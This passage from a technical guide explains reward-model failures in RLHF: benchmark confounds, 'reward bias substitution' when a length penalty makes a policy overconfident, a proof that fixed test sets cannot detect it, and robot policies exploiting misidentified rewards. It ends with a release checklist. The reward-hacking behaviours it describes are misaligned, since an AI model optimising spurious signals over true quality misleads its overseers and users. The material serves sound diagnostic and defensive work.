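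Benchmarks need balance checks too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for surface features that predict the labels, and applies it to the newer RewardBench 2. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer, so a reward model that had overcorrected for length would gain points there. Length also predicted the labels in the part made up of ties.

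A team can build a similar test from its own policy's outputs. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) starts from 300 preference pairs. A language model rewrites the text, then shortens the rewrite without changing its content, and the test records which version the reward model scores higher. *Personalized RewardBench* also uses a language model to reword every answer, then checks whether the reward model's preferences stay the same.

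Averages over such tests can hide opposite errors. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and profession, so the overall bias was near zero. They also found that a test's wording can greatly change the result. One reward model scored 39% on correctly matched pairs of moral judgements when asked a generic question, and 99.6% when the prompt stated the task. A team should rule out a problem with the test's wording before attributing a low score to the pairs.

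### When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model can pass all these tests and still train a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. Spurious features, which don't affect true quality, tend to be correlated with one another. If engineers stop rewarding one of them, the policy can still raise its score through the others.

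To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a widely used reward model. They changed the reward to

r(q, A) − λ · (tokens in A)/100,

so that every 100 tokens cost λ points. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
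| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open questions. A team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so ordinary RLHF was not the cause. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

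Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers highly. They did not test this explanation directly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The evidence that the penalty reduced accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that optimisation moved to confidence. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

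### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution. Their proof uses outputs with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and people care only about quality. The original reward model gives each feature a weight of 1, and the corrected one changes the weight on length to 0.

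Suppose each feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in the reference policy's outputs. Training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from that policy shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Dropping length from the reward therefore changes the trained policy's averages by

change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence)/β
change in quality = −ρ(length, quality)/β,

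where ρ is the correlation in the reference policy's outputs. The table shows four possible reference policies, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
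| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward models and the test set are the same in all four cases, so every score on that test set is the same too, even if the score uses the true quality of each output. Any change in another spurious feature counts as substitution, including the fall in the third row. If hedging makes answers longer, the correlation between length and confidence is negative, and confidence rises instead.

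The proof depends on the test outputs not coming from the reference policy. If they do, a team can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each output by exp(r/β), as in the formula for the best policy. This first check takes little compute, but it becomes unreliable when training changes the policy a lot. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2β, 1,000 weighted outputs give about as much information as 18 outputs sampled directly from the trained policy.

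A second proof shows that we can tell the outcomes apart if we know how average quality and the other spurious features differ between policies trained with and without the correction. This comparison requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features to watch, and it can't detect a shift to a feature that isn't on the list.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that its method had succeeded. In five, the policy's quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the researchers' own tests. Twelve others reported a better policy but did not measure enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the method's effect on the policy's quality.

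### From penalties to matched pairs

The impossibility proof covers corrections that reduce the reward's reliance on a feature. Lamparth and colleagues give no separate proof for methods that change the training pairs, though they expect the same conclusion to hold. The remedy still applies to these methods, because it compares two trained policies, regardless of how engineers produced them. Lamparth and colleagues did not train a policy on matched pairs in any of their experiments.

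Matched pairs may well have a similar problem. When two answers have the same length, the one that uses 30 words to hedge has 30 fewer for content. Annotators who choose the answer with more content will then seem to prefer confidence. The length of the model's answers may also drift, because pairs of equal length don't determine how much weight the reward model gives to length.

Related methods have had side effects of this kind. *Patterning in Practice* reweights training pairs to make a reward model rely less on style. Lamparth and colleagues report that the model's accuracy then fell by 44 points on easy comparisons for harmless requests that a model should answer. The new weights had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. In *A Long Way to Go*, balancing one dataset by length lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67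 to 0.62, yet the resulting policy won just 44% of simulated comparisons with the ordinary one. These results make substitution plausible for matched data, but they don't show how often it happens.

### High accuracy with a failed policy

A reward model can mislead a policy even without the correction that substitution involves. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 pairs each, which a program labeled using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

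| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot approached the person's mouth from the front in almost every recorded run. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and the robot learned to spin its arm. The held-out pairs contained too little of either behaviour to reveal these errors.

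Tien and colleagues also checked that the learning algorithm wasn't at fault. In the reaching task, the spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the good policy scored 3.4, so the algorithm had optimized the reward it was given. A team can run the same check by using its learned reward to score both its trained policy's outputs and outputs that people know to be better.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a simpler case from a video game. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Matching a variable in every pair creates the same kind of problem, because the comparisons can't show whether that variable should affect the reward.

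Collecting new pairs from the trained policy helps to fill such gaps, but the older pairs remain necessary. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models after training and used them to train new agents from scratch. When the original agent, a simulated running robot, practised more between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the new agents performed worse. The researchers suspect that most of the labelled segments then showed good running, so the reward model learned little about how to improve on bad running. They saw no clear effect like this in simpler environments. Keeping early pairs, including those that show clumsy behaviour, is an easy precaution.

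### From symptom to repair

The table lists the most likely fault for each symptom. Most symptoms have other possible causes, so it is worth testing a fix on a small batch of pairs first.

| Symptom | Likely design fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer is slightly longer in most matched pairs | The tolerance allows a one-sided difference | Choose pairs so that each answer is longer equally often |
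| A style-only classifier picks the better answer | The writer's or rewriter's style marks quality | Edit better and weaker answers equally often; mix the sources |
| Matched pairs have many ties and skips | The answers are too alike | Widen the quality gap; generate more varied candidates |
| Chosen answers often score lower on safety | Annotators are judging presentation, or the instructions are unclear | Clarify the instructions; add pairs that set presentation against safety |
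| Accuracy is good on natural pairs and near chance on matched ones | The reward model relies on a confound | Add matched pairs and pairs with the difference reversed |
| Accuracy is good on matched pairs and poor on natural ones | The weight on the matched variable is missing | Add pairs in which it differs |
| Reward is unrelated to length overall but not within prompts | The correction compares different prompts | Refit it within prompts |
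| The targeted bias shrinks and another feature drifts | Substitution | Add pairs that vary the drifting feature separately |
| The reward model prefers the trained policy's bad outputs to good ones | Poor coverage | Label the policy's outputs against better ones |
| An agent lingers in one phase | Unknown constants between phases | Add linking pairs |

### A rule for release

Before releasing a reward model or a policy trained on it, a team can run a trial in five steps:

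1. Freeze the reward model and train a trial policy from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference policies from different model families. Several runs of each are better than one, given how much their four runs varied. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers per prompt is a cheaper substitute.
2. Give the trial and reference policies the same new prompts. Compare the outputs on length, formatting, stated confidence, sycophancy and refusals, and on quality as judged by people or by a model that played no part in the reward.
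3. Compare each change with a limit set before the trial. Detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 680 outputs from each policy.
4. Have people compare the trial policy's outputs with one another and with the reference policy's. Set some of these pairs aside as a test and add the rest to the training data.
5. Release only if people prefer the trial policy, no feature has passed its limit, and the reward model predicts the new choices about as well as the old ones. Otherwise, repair the design, retrain the reward model and run the trial again.

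Some drift is welcome, since people may want longer answers than the reference policy gives. The comparisons in step 4 can show whether they do, if some pairs differ mainly in the feature that drifted. A few annotators should also read trial outputs without a checklist and write down anything odd, because the measurements cover only features someone thought to list.
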